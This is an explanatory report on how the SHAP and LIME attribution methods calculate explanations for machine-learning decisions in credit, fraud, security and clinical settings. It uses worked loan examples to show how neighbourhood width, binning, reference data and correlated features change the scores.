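# SHAP and LIME in high-stakes AI systems: how they work, what they cost and where they fail as evidence

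## What SHAP and LIME are for

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. If a bank uses a model to estimate how likely an applicant is to default on a loan, either method can give each fact about the applicant a number for how much it contributed to the estimate. In their general forms, both methods change the model's inputs and record how the output changes, so they don't need access to the model's inner workings.

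Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any kind of model. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It adapts a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a total among the players who produced it. Banks, insurers, security teams and hospitals now use these methods to try to explain models that people cannot otherwise follow.

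### One refused application

In an invented case, a woman applies for a £6,000 loan, and the bank's model estimates a 31% chance that she will default. The average for all applicants is 12%, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses her.

The model based its 31% estimate on four features, which are inputs such as income or the number of missed payments. Real credit models can have hundreds. The estimate combines the results of several hundred small decision trees, each a short chain of if-then rules. Although anyone can read one tree, nobody can hold all of them in mind, which makes this a black-box model, meaning one whose workings people cannot follow. A much simpler model would also be a black box to the bank if the bank had bought it from a supplier who would not disclose the rules.

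The bank now runs SHAP on the application and gets a short list.

| Feature | Her value | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | +11 points |
| Existing debt | £9,000 | +7 points |
| Time in current job | 8 months | +4 points |
| Income | £34,000 | −3 points |

Each number in the last column is an attribution score, which SHAP or LIME gives a feature to express its contribution to one output. The four scores add up to 19 points, the difference between her 31% and the average of 12%. SHAP's scores always add up to this difference, but LIME's don't have to, because LIME gets them by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of the application.

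The list is a post-hoc explanation, which means a separate procedure produced it after the bank had trained the model. Running SHAP did not change the model's output of 31%.

The scores in the table explain only the estimate of 31%. The refusal also depends on the 20% limit, which the bank chose and which is not in the table. The scores also describe the model, not borrowers in general. The +11 is the amount that two missed payments added to this estimate. Finding out whether missing payments makes people more likely to default would require evidence about people.

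### One decision or the whole model

The table is a local explanation because it covers one decision. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many decisions. The bank could get one by running SHAP on last year's 100,000 applications and averaging the size of each feature's scores. It might find that debt matters most overall, even though missed payments mattered most for this applicant. Both can be true because most applicants have no missed payments.

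Global and local explanations suit different readers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International Settlements, associates global explanations mainly with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers who want to know the reasons for a credit decision. The split is rough, since a regulator investigating a complaint wants the local explanation too.

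### Two words that change places

The same paper defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced its output, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand how the model's inner workings produced it. A single decision tree is interpretable because a reader can trace the path from the inputs to the result. So is a generalised additive model, which sums a separate effect for each feature. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues hold that every interpretable model is also explainable but not the reverse, because a person may be able to give reasons for the output of a model whose workings nobody can trace. SHAP and LIME exist for models of that kind, and on these definitions they make a model more explainable without making it more interpretable.

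Other bodies define explainability and interpretability differently, and some reverse the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses explainability for how a decision was made, and interpretability for why it was made and what it means to the user. US banking agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Under the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), people affected by an outcome should get information simple enough to show them how it came about. Much of the academic literature treats the two words as synonyms. After workshops with 13 banks, ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central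 Bank that oversees large banks, noted that the banks had no uniform understanding of explainability.

A list of attribution scores partly meets the US agencies' definition, since it connects inputs to an output. It meets the PRA's less well, because that definition concerns the workings of the model. A firm that promises "explainability" and supplies SHAP scores may therefore have kept its promise under one definition but not the other. Explainability is also a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a supervisor who assesses whether a model is explainable could conclude "yes, to a certain extent".

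### Credit, fraud, intrusions and patients

This report covers settings in which a model's output feeds directly into daily decisions about people. Credit is the most familiar example. At the banks that took part in ECB Banking Supervision's workshops, credit-scoring models mostly support staff who make the decision, though some banks fully automate small retail loans. Fraud models at the same banks flag suspicious activity in real time.

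Intrusion detection resembles fraud review. A model scores log-ins and network traffic for signs of an attacker, and a security analyst investigates the events with the highest scores. In clinical support, a model may use a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate how likely a dangerous infection is, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do.

These settings all involve a high volume of data. A large bank handles far more card payments in a day than its staff could inspect, and a hospital ward produces new readings around the clock. Time is also limited, because a payment is waiting to go through or an intruder is already moving between machines. Mistakes can deny a family a loan, block a traveller's card abroad or delay a patient's treatment. Software therefore has to explain case after case within the time available, and somebody may act on an explanation within minutes.

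AI systems increasingly make decisions without a human reviewing them first. The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 10% said their banks already used AI to make credit or risk decisions autonomously, and 76% expected such decisions at scale within five years. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, paid for the survey, so the forecast deserves some caution.

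### Four people and their questions

Four kinds of people use explanations in these systems, and they want different things from them.

The developer, who builds and maintains the model, wants to know what it has learned and whether any of that is a mistake. One case is seldom enough to tell, so developers look for patterns over thousands of cases, such as large scores for a feature that ought to be irrelevant.

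A loan officer, fraud analyst or nurse working through a queue of cases has to decide what to check in each one and whether to go along with the model. For the refused application, the loan officer sees the +11 for missed payments and checks the credit file to find out whether the two missed payments are real or a clerical error.

The person affected by a decision wants to know why it was made and what they could change. Attribution scores address the first question more directly than the second. The FSI paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeats an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer learns which factors counted, but not how much less they would pay with a different car. The paper suggests that laypeople may be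 better served by a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved their mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

The last group is auditors, which here means internal auditors, independent model validators and outside supervisors. They ask whether the firm can show that the model works as documented and that its decisions rest on acceptable grounds. This is part of model risk management, the controls by which a financial firm documents, validates and monitors its models. Auditors have reason to question the explanation as well as the model, including who ran SHAP, with what settings, and whether a second run would give the same list.

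These needs conflict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work on cognitive load that says people can follow only about seven rules at a time. A reviewer or a customer therefore needs a short list, even when the model has 200 features, while an auditor may need all 200. Yet according to the FSI paper, most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences.

### How common the methods are

The newest large survey of financial firms is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the scope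 limit such comparisons.

The figures for SHAP by name come from the previous survey round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that used AI, 81% applied some explainability method, and more than half used three or more. The most popular method was feature importance, a general ranking of a model's features, at 72%. SHAP was second at 64%, so LIME was not in the top two. Only about 88 of the 118 respondents were using AI, so the 64% who used SHAP were fewer than 60 firms. The percentages are also of firms, so a bank that ran SHAP on one model counts the same as one that ran it on all its models.

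The mix of models that firms use probably helped SHAP, which has a fast version made for decision trees. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of all the uses of AI that firms reported in 2024, far more than any other type of model. Fraud detection and cybersecurity were among the most common applications, with 33% of respondents using AI for fraud detection and 37% for cybersecurity.

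Foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of the AI uses reported in 2024. Generative AI, a roughly comparable category, made up 56% of the systems reported in 2026, according to DIGIT. The share of AI systems with SHAP attached may well have fallen, even if as many firms use it as before.

Other trends favour methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier, and 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external systems as a constraint. In the FT Longitude survey, 63% of the executives said they would consider less transparent AI in exchange for better performance. Some supervisors have also encouraged the use of these methods. The IAIS has suggested that insurers could allow a complex model only alongside a tool such as Shapley values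 or LIME, provided they recognise the tools' limits.

### Three standards for an explanation

Wide use shows that firms find the scores convenient or that someone asks for them. Whether the scores are any good is a separate question with three parts.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Stability is how consistently repeated runs, or nearly identical cases, receive the same explanation. Fitness for a purpose is how well an explanation lets a particular user answer the question they need to answer.

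An explanation can meet one of these standards and miss another. If the bank runs SHAP on the refused application ten times and gets +11 for missed payments every time, the explanation is stable, at least for this case. It is still unfaithful if the model's estimate hardly depends on missed payments. If the +11 is both stable and faithful, the loan officer knows which entry in the credit file to check, but the applicant still does not know whether the bank would lend to her next year.

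## How LIME and SHAP calculate an explanation

LIME and SHAP both rerun the model on altered copies of a case. They differ in how much weight they give each copy and in how they turn the outputs into attribution scores. An invented model, small enough to check by hand, shows the difference.

A lender scores applicants on three yes-or-no features. M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, D is 1 if they have high debt, and H is 1 if they own their home. The formula is:

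risk score = 10 + 30M + 10D + 20MD

The last term adds 20 points only when an applicant has both a missed payment and high debt. The lender records H, but the formula does not use it. One applicant has all three features and scores 70. The explanation compares her with a reference case that has none of them and scores 10. A different reference case could produce different scores.

The gap to explain is 60 points. The formula assigns 30 points to the missed payment and 10 to the debt, regardless of other factors. The other 20 apply only when both are present. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is the only part of this example that LIME and SHAP treat differently.

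### LIME fits a simple model near one case

A black-box model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME therefore fits a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the black-box model that only has to be accurate near that case.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a version of LIME that first represents the case as a set of binary variables. Each variable is 1 when a particular component of the case is present and 0 when it is absent. The components are words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image, which LIME greys out to mark them as absent. LIME uses this representation to make the explanation understandable to people, since the model's own inputs may be unreadable.

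LIME then makes perturbed copies of the case by turning off switches at random. It converts each copy back into a form the model accepts, runs the model and records the output. It weights each copy by how closely it resembles the original, so copies that have lost most of their components get a low weight. LIME then fits the surrogate, usually a linear model, to the weighted outputs. In a linear model, each component adds a fixed amount, and those amounts are the attribution scores.

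Ribeiro and colleagues put all this into one objective:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the case to explain, and ξ(x) is its explanation.
- f is the black-box model.
- G is a family of models that people can read, such as linear models or short decision trees, and g is one member of the family.
- πₓ is the weight that each copy gets for its closeness to x.
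- L is a measure of how badly g imitates f, with the errors on close copies counting most.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model.

For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors. For each copy z, LIME squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's, then multiplies it by the weight πₓ(z). This weight is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is small, the weights fall quickly with distance and only copies nearly identical to x matter, whereas a large σ gives nearly all copies similar weights.

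Ribeiro and colleagues limited the list to K features by making the penalty Ω infinite for any surrogate that uses more. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the surrogate on those alone. The researchers set K to 10 in simulated tests and to 6 when they asked people to choose between two models.

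"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes two weaknesses. First, some behaviour can't be explained by switching parts of the input on or off. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example, no patch of pixels accounts for the label. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear surrogate will imitate it well. For this second problem, the paper proposes measuring the surrogate's fit on the perturbed copies and showing the user the result.

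### The width of the neighbourhood changes the scores

With three features there are only eight possible copies of the applicant, including the unaltered one, so the lender can run them all instead of drawing a random sample. Suppose LIME multiplies a copy's weight by w for each feature that is off. The unaltered copy then has a weight of 1, a copy with one feature off has a weight of w, a copy with two off has w², and the copy with all three off has w³. The exponential formula above takes this form when the squared distance is the number of features that are off. A narrower neighbourhood means a smaller w.

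The best fit then depends on one quantity, p = 1/(1 + w), the share of the total weight on copies where a given feature is on. A missed payment adds 30 points in copies without high debt and 50 in copies with it, so its weighted average effect, which is its LIME score, is 30 + 20p. By the same reasoning, high debt gets 10 + 20p and H gets 0. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derived the general result for games in which players join independently of one another.

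| w | p | Score for M | Score for D | Sum of the scores | Surrogate's output for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 43.3 | 23.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 46 | 26 | 72 | 69.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 48.2 | 28.2 | 76.4 | 69.8 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 70 |

Every row uses the same applicant, model and reference case. Changing only the width moves the score for the missed payment from 40 to 50.

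At w = 0.25 the LIME scores sum to 72, although the gap is 60, because each feature's score includes 16 of the 20 joint points, or 32 in total. LIME scores are slopes, so they need not add up to the gap. Close to this applicant, each feature matters more than its share of the gap. Removing the missed payment alone would lower the model's output by 50 points, and removing the debt alone would lower it by 30.

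The last column includes the surrogate's constant, which is −2.8 at w = 0.25. A narrower neighbourhood brings the surrogate's output for the applicant closer to the true 70 but makes the surrogate fit worse further away. When all copies count equally, the scores sum to 60, but the surrogate's output for the applicant is 65.

Without the formula's joint term, the scores would be 30 and 10 at every width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that the width has no influence on LIME's scores for a linear model. The width matters for models whose features interact, which are the models people want LIME for.

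The user may never look at the width setting. The LIME library's documentation gives a default of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns in the data. For three columns, that is about 1.3, which gives a w of about 0.74. If the copies cover the eight combinations evenly, the scores are then roughly 41.5 and 21.5.

However, the library does not cover them evenly, because it draws each value of a yes-or-no feature as often as that value occurs in the training data. If only one past applicant in five had high debt, most copies would lack the high debt that makes a missed payment have such a large effect, and the score for M would drop to about 35.

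*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a width of 0.1 and 200 copies per case, compared with the library's default of 5,000 copies. Its width may not be on the same scale as the library's, because the study used different software. In both cases, however, someone chose the neighbourhood rather than deriving it from the model.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the library's default satisfactory. In their tests on a model of wine data, some scores changed sign as the width varied.

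### SHAP divides the gap

SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the reference case among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players in a cooperative game and the model's output as what they produce together. A coalition S is a set of features that SHAP treats as known while the rest are absent, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. In the example, an absent feature takes its value from the reference case, so v is 10 for the empty coalition, 40 for M alone, 20 for D alone, and 70 for M and D together. Adding H to any of these coalitions does not change v.

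If we add the features one at a time, we can credit each with the change it makes to the model's output. If we add the missed payment before the debt, each gets a credit of 30. If we add the debt first, it gets only 10 and the missed payment gets 50. The credits depend on the order, which the model does not specify.

Shapley averaged each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Three features can join in six orders, and M comes before D in half of them, so M gets the average of 30 and 50, which is 40. D gets the average of 30 and 10, which is 20. H adds nothing in any order, so it gets 0. The scores sum to 60 because the changes take the prediction from 10 to 70 in every order.

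Written as a formula, the score φᵢ of feature i is:

φᵢ = the sum, over every coalition S without i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in the coalition S. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The second bracket is the change when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 when S contains both of the other features. For the missed payment, the sum is 30/3 + 50/6 + 30/6 + 50/3, which is again 40.

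The 2017 paper states the formula twice, and only the first version is suitable for writing code. The second, in the main theorem, sums over coalitions that already contain i but uses the weights for coalitions that do not. For the full set, it would require the factorial of −1, which is undefined. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, gives the correct weights for this sum.

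### Why Shapley's rule and not another

Many other rules would also share out 60 points. Lundberg and Lee defend this one with a list of properties that an additive explanation ought to have:

- Local accuracy: the reference score plus all the attribution scores equals the model's output for the case.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case itself gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, its score does not fall.

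Consistency, the least obvious of these properties, means that a feature's score can't fall if the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. Suppose the lender retrains the model and the joint term rises from 20 to 30. Both features now contribute more in some coalitions and less in none, and their SHAP scores rise to 45 and 25. Without consistency, a scoring rule could lower a feature's score even though the model relied on it more.

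Lundberg and Lee use a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young to argue that Shapley's rule is the only one with all three properties. Young also required symmetry, which means that two features with identical contributions to every coalition get identical scores. Lundberg and Lee considered symmetry redundant for explanations, but Van Batenburg produced a counterexample to show that it is needed.

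For example, suppose a rule always adds the features in the order the database lists them, with M before D. M and D then get 30 each. The scores sum to 60 and the rule is consistent, but D gets all 20 joint points merely because it comes later in the list. Symmetry excludes this rule. The correction doesn't change SHAP's scores, because Shapley values are already symmetric.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the rule matched the intuitions of volunteers from an online marketplace for small tasks. One group of 30 considered a sickness score that was 5 when a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient had both, and 0 when the patient had neither. Another group, of 52, divided a $5 profit among three men, which depended on the highest quiz score among them. The men had answered five, four and no questions correctly, so Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The volunteers'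 answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods.

That is fair evidence that Shapley's rule matches how people divide credit for a total. But the volunteers had to divide credit, so the result doesn't show whether people who receive an explanation want credit divided at all.

The uniqueness theorem has a similar limit, because it singles out one set of scores only after somebody has decided what an absent feature means. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley scores that differ in that decision. The theorem also doesn't matter to a reader who doesn't need the scores to add up, such as one who wants to know how the model behaves close to the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed,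 because the answer depends on which properties one prefers. That seems right for the example, where 40 and 46 are correct answers to different questions.

### The same regression with different weights

The two methods are closer relatives than their origins suggest. A list of SHAP scores has the same form as LIME's linear surrogate, namely a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature that is on. Lundberg and Lee therefore asked which settings would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The answer was to drop the complexity penalty Ω, keep the squared errors and give each coalition the weight:

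π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The method that uses these weights is KernelSHAP.

For the empty and the full coalition, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the surrogate has to match the model exactly. In practice, the software imposes two constraints instead: the constant equals the reference score, and the attribution scores sum to the gap between the prediction and the reference score. Among the other coalitions, the weights are largest for the very small and the very large. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. This makes some sense because small coalitions show what a feature does almost alone, and large ones show what it does when nearly everything else is known.

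With three features, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression is easy to do by hand. If M's score is a, the surrogate gives the coalition of M alone a value of a. That coalition actually scores 30 points above the reference, so the error is the difference between a and 30. The coalition of D and H scores 10 above the reference. Since the three feature scores must sum to 60, the surrogate gives this coalition 60 − a, and the error is the difference between a and 50. No other coalition's error depends on a alone, and the sum of these two squared errors is smallest when a is 40, midway between 30 and 50. The same steps give D a score of 20, midway between 10 and 30, and H a score of 0. The three scores sum to 60, as required. The orders of joining also produced the numbers 30 and 50.

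The next table sets the two regressions side by side, with w = 0.25 for LIME.

| Features that are on | Model's score | LIME's weight | LIME's surrogate | KernelSHAP's weight | KernelSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, D and H | 70 | 1 | 69.2 | infinite | 70 |
| M and D | 70 | 0.25 | 69.2 | 1/3 | 70 |
| M and H | 40 | 0.25 | 43.2 | 1/3 | 50 |
| D and H | 20 | 0.25 | 23.2 | 1/3 | 30 |
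| M | 40 | 0.063 | 43.2 | 1/3 | 50 |
| D | 20 | 0.063 | 23.2 | 1/3 | 30 |
| H | 10 | 0.063 | −2.8 | 1/3 | 10 |
| None | 10 | 0.016 | −2.8 | infinite | 10 |

KernelSHAP's surrogate matches the model exactly for the applicant and the reference case, but is 10 points too high in all four rows that have only one of M and D. LIME's surrogate is within about three points of the model in those rows, but gives the reference case an impossible risk score of −2.8. LIME's surrogate clearly imitates the model better near the applicant. KernelSHAP's has larger errors there because its feature scores must add up to the difference between the model's risk scores for the applicant and the reference case.

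The link between Shapley values and regression is older than machine-learning explanations. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits it to 1988 work by the economist Abraham Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they noticed the parallel while writing their paper. The SHAP library's documentation describes KernelSHAP's output as both Shapley values and the coefficients of a local linear regression.

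The regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes every coalition. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, so KernelSHAP normally uses a sample of them, and its estimates get closer to the Shapley values as the sample grows. TreeSHAP avoids this sampling for models made of decision trees.

If every coalition has the same weight and there are no constraints, the regression produces Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power, rather than the usual LIME or SHAP scores. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that only the weighting separates this regression from related ones. The row with w = 1 in the earlier table shows this case. Its scores of 40 and 20 matched SHAP's because only pairs of features interact in the example. If some points required three features together, Shapley's rule would give each feature a third of them, and the equal-weight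 regression would give each a quarter.

Marichal and Mathonet describe the Shapley value as a centre of mass of the whole family of weighted scores, meaning their average over every p from 0 to 1. In the example, the score for M is 30 + 20p, which averages to 40. LIME uses a single value of p between 0.5 and 1, which keeps the neighbourhood around the applicant. SHAP averages over the full range, including low values of p that describe neighbourhoods around the reference case. SHAP's scores therefore depend as much on the model's behaviour near the reference case as on its behaviour near the applicant, although people call both methods local because they explain one decision.

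### Incomes, balances and other numbers

Real credit data consist largely of numbers, not on/off values. KernelSHAP uses the applicant's value when a feature is in the coalition and a value from the reference data when it is not. By default, the LIME library divides each numerical feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. A feature's switch is on if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's.

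According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the library makes a copy by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from it. The copy's weight depends on how many features have changed bins, not on how far their values have moved. A £1 change in income counts if it crosses a bin's edge, but a change of thousands of pounds within the bin does not.

For example, a linear model might subtract half a point of risk for every £1,000 of income. The average income is £33,000, and the averages in the four bins are £16,000, £26,000, £34,000 and £56,000. Two applicants earn £31,000 and £39,000, and both fall in the third bin. For a linear model, with the features treated as independent, SHAP multiplies the model's coefficient by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. The applicant earning £31,000 gets +1 point because she earns £2,000 less than average, and the applicant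 earning £39,000 gets −3 points.

LIME multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the average income in the applicant's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Here that difference is about £1,300, so both applicants get about −0.7. Income therefore lowers the first applicant's risk in LIME's explanation but raises it in SHAP's. This disagreement comes from the bins and from the two methods' different standards of comparison. Interactions play no part in it because the model is a straight line.

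Garreau and von Luxburg proved that two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even when the model gives them different outputs. Such an explanation can't have local accuracy for both cases. They also found that the scores can depend on the number of bins. When they explained a linear model's output for a case in the middle of the range, the scores were substantial with four bins but all close to zero with five, because the middle bin's average then equalled the mean of the others.

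The same analysis also found strengths in LIME. With many copies and no feature selection, its scores settle on definite values, for which the analysis gives formulas. A feature the model ignores gets a score of 0, apart from sampling noise, and for a linear model each score is proportional to the feature's coefficient. A user who cares about exact incomes can also choose more bins or turn binning off.

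### What the scores state

SHAP's 40 for the missed payment is the average change in the model's output when M goes from its reference value to the applicant's, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. This average differs from the effect of changing M in either specific case. Removing the missed payment from the applicant's record would lower her score by 50, from 70 to 20, while adding a missed payment to the reference case would raise the output by 30.

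LIME's value of 46 is the slope of a weighted linear fit. With closeness set at w = 0.25, the weighted average score is 46 points higher among copies of this applicant with a missed payment than among copies without one. The 46 has no definite meaning unless w, or the width used to calculate it, is also given.

The sickness score from Lundberg and Lee's experiment shows how much the two readings can differ. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives the fever and the cough +1 each, because a symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, which averages to +1. LIME's score for each symptom is 5 − 8p, which is +1 when all copies count equally and −1.4 at w = 0.25. Both signs are defensible, because the two symptoms together raise the score from 0 to 2, but removing either one would raise it from 2 to 5. A doctor would therefore be wrong to take the fever's +1 to mean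 that the score would be lower without the fever.

As with the refused loan, these numbers don't show what causes default. A lost job might cause both missed payments and default, in which case M could still help the model predict default without causing it. Features also seldom change one at a time. An applicant who borrows to catch up on a payment changes both M and D, but the calculation varies M while holding D fixed.

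Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference cases. The results can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Users rarely state these assumptions, and the data satisfy them even less often. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing association with causation a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields.

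Both methods give H a score of 0 because the formula doesn't use it. Owning a home might still make people much more likely to repay, even though the lender's model doesn't account for it.

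## What it means to leave a feature out

SHAP works out what a feature adds by comparing the model's output with and without it, but most models can't run with an input missing. A credit model that expects an income needs a number in that field. SHAP therefore has to fill in a value for every absent feature, and the scores depend on where those values come from.

In the lender example, the replacement values came from a single reference case. SHAP software more often takes them from background data, a set of reference cases such as a sample of past applicants. It replaces the left-out features with values from each background case in turn, then averages the model's outputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used 100 background cases for the versions of SHAP that need them.

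### Ways to fill the gap

Suppose a coalition includes an applicant's two missed payments but leaves out her debt. SHAP with a fixed baseline replaces her debt with that of one chosen reference case. Marginal SHAP uses the debts of all the background applicants, whatever their payment records. Conditional SHAP uses only the debts of background applicants who also missed two payments, who probably owe more than average.

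In symbols, x is the case, S is the coalition, r is the reference case and X is a case drawn from the background data:

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere)
- Marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x on S, X elsewhere) over all background cases
- Conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over cases where X equals x on S

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight versions, including these three. The fixed baseline accounts for two of the eight because they tested it with zeros and with means.

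| Version | Source of the absent values | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One chosen reference case | Scores depend heavily on the choice |
| Uniform | Any value within a set range, all equally likely | Ignores which values are common |
| Marginal | Background cases, with all absent values from the same case | Values may clash with the known features |
| Joint-marginal | Background data, with each absent value drawn separately | Values may also clash with each other |
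| Conditional | Cases that match on the known features | Hard to estimate with many features |
| Search counterfactual | An altered case that gets a target output | Slow, and the scores vary widely |
| Filtered conditional | Background cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range, such as approved applicants | Small changes to the case can alter the scores a lot |

All of these are Shapley values, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which one to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) prefer the fixed baseline and prove a separate uniqueness result for it, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

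### The reference can change the main reason

The lender's formula was 10 + 30M + 10D + 20MD, where M is 1 for a missed payment, D is 1 for high debt, and each is 0 otherwise. The applicant had both and scored 70. Against a reference case with neither, SHAP attributed 40 points to the missed payment and 20 to the debt.

If the reference applicant instead has a missed payment and low debt, their score is 40 and the gap shrinks to 30 points. Both people have missed a payment, so switching M between their values changes nothing and M gets 0. All 30 points go to the debt. The main reason for the refusal has changed, although the model and the applicant are the same.

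Using more background cases reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A marginal score is the average of the scores SHAP would give against each background case separately. If a share q of the background cases resemble the second reference and the rest resemble the first, the missed payment gets 40 − 40q and the debt gets 20 + 10q, so debt becomes the main reason once q exceeds 40%. A bank that took its background data from a collections department could therefore report a different main reason from a bank that sampled all applicants.

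Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference. A row of zeros, for instance, might describe a newborn with no income. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that using the average is also a problem, because SHAP scores then explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one, and there may be no case that would get the average. If q is one half, the average score in the background data is 25, but the lender's formula can only produce 10, 20, 40 or 70.

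### When two features always agree

Marginal and conditional SHAP give different results when features are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with a model that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. In the data, the two inputs are always equal and each is 1 half of the time, so the average output is 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above the average, and SHAP divides that difference between x1 and x2.

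| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP differ only when x2 alone is known. Marginal SHAP then draws x1 from all cases, and the output averages 0.5. Revealing x1 therefore adds 0.5 in either order and revealing x2 adds nothing, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. Conditional SHAP draws x1 only from cases where x2 is 1. In all of those x1 is also 1, so the output is 1. Whichever feature is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25 over the two orders.

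Suppose an output of 1 now means a refusal, x1 records whether an applicant lives in a certain district, and x2 records whether she belongs to an ethnic minority. The lender refuses every member of the minority and nobody else, because the district is a perfect proxy for ethnicity. Yet the marginal score for ethnicity is zero. This correctly describes the formula, but a reader could easily take it to mean that ethnicity has nothing to do with who gets a loan.

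The conditional score of 0.25 reveals the link, but both features would also get 0.25 if the model used ethnicity directly and ignored the district. Conditional SHAP depends only on the model's outputs for combinations that occur in the data, and both models give the same outputs for those. Marginal SHAP would distinguish them, because the model that uses ethnicity would get scores of 0 for the district and 0.5 for ethnicity. Neither version shows the disparity as plainly as the refusal rates, which are 100% for the minority and 0% for everyone else.

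Conditional scores also depend on how many related features are on the list. If the lender adds a third column that always matches the first two, three features share the 0.5 and the score for ethnicity falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a duplicate can also change the scores of features that it doesn't duplicate. Two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could therefore report different scores.

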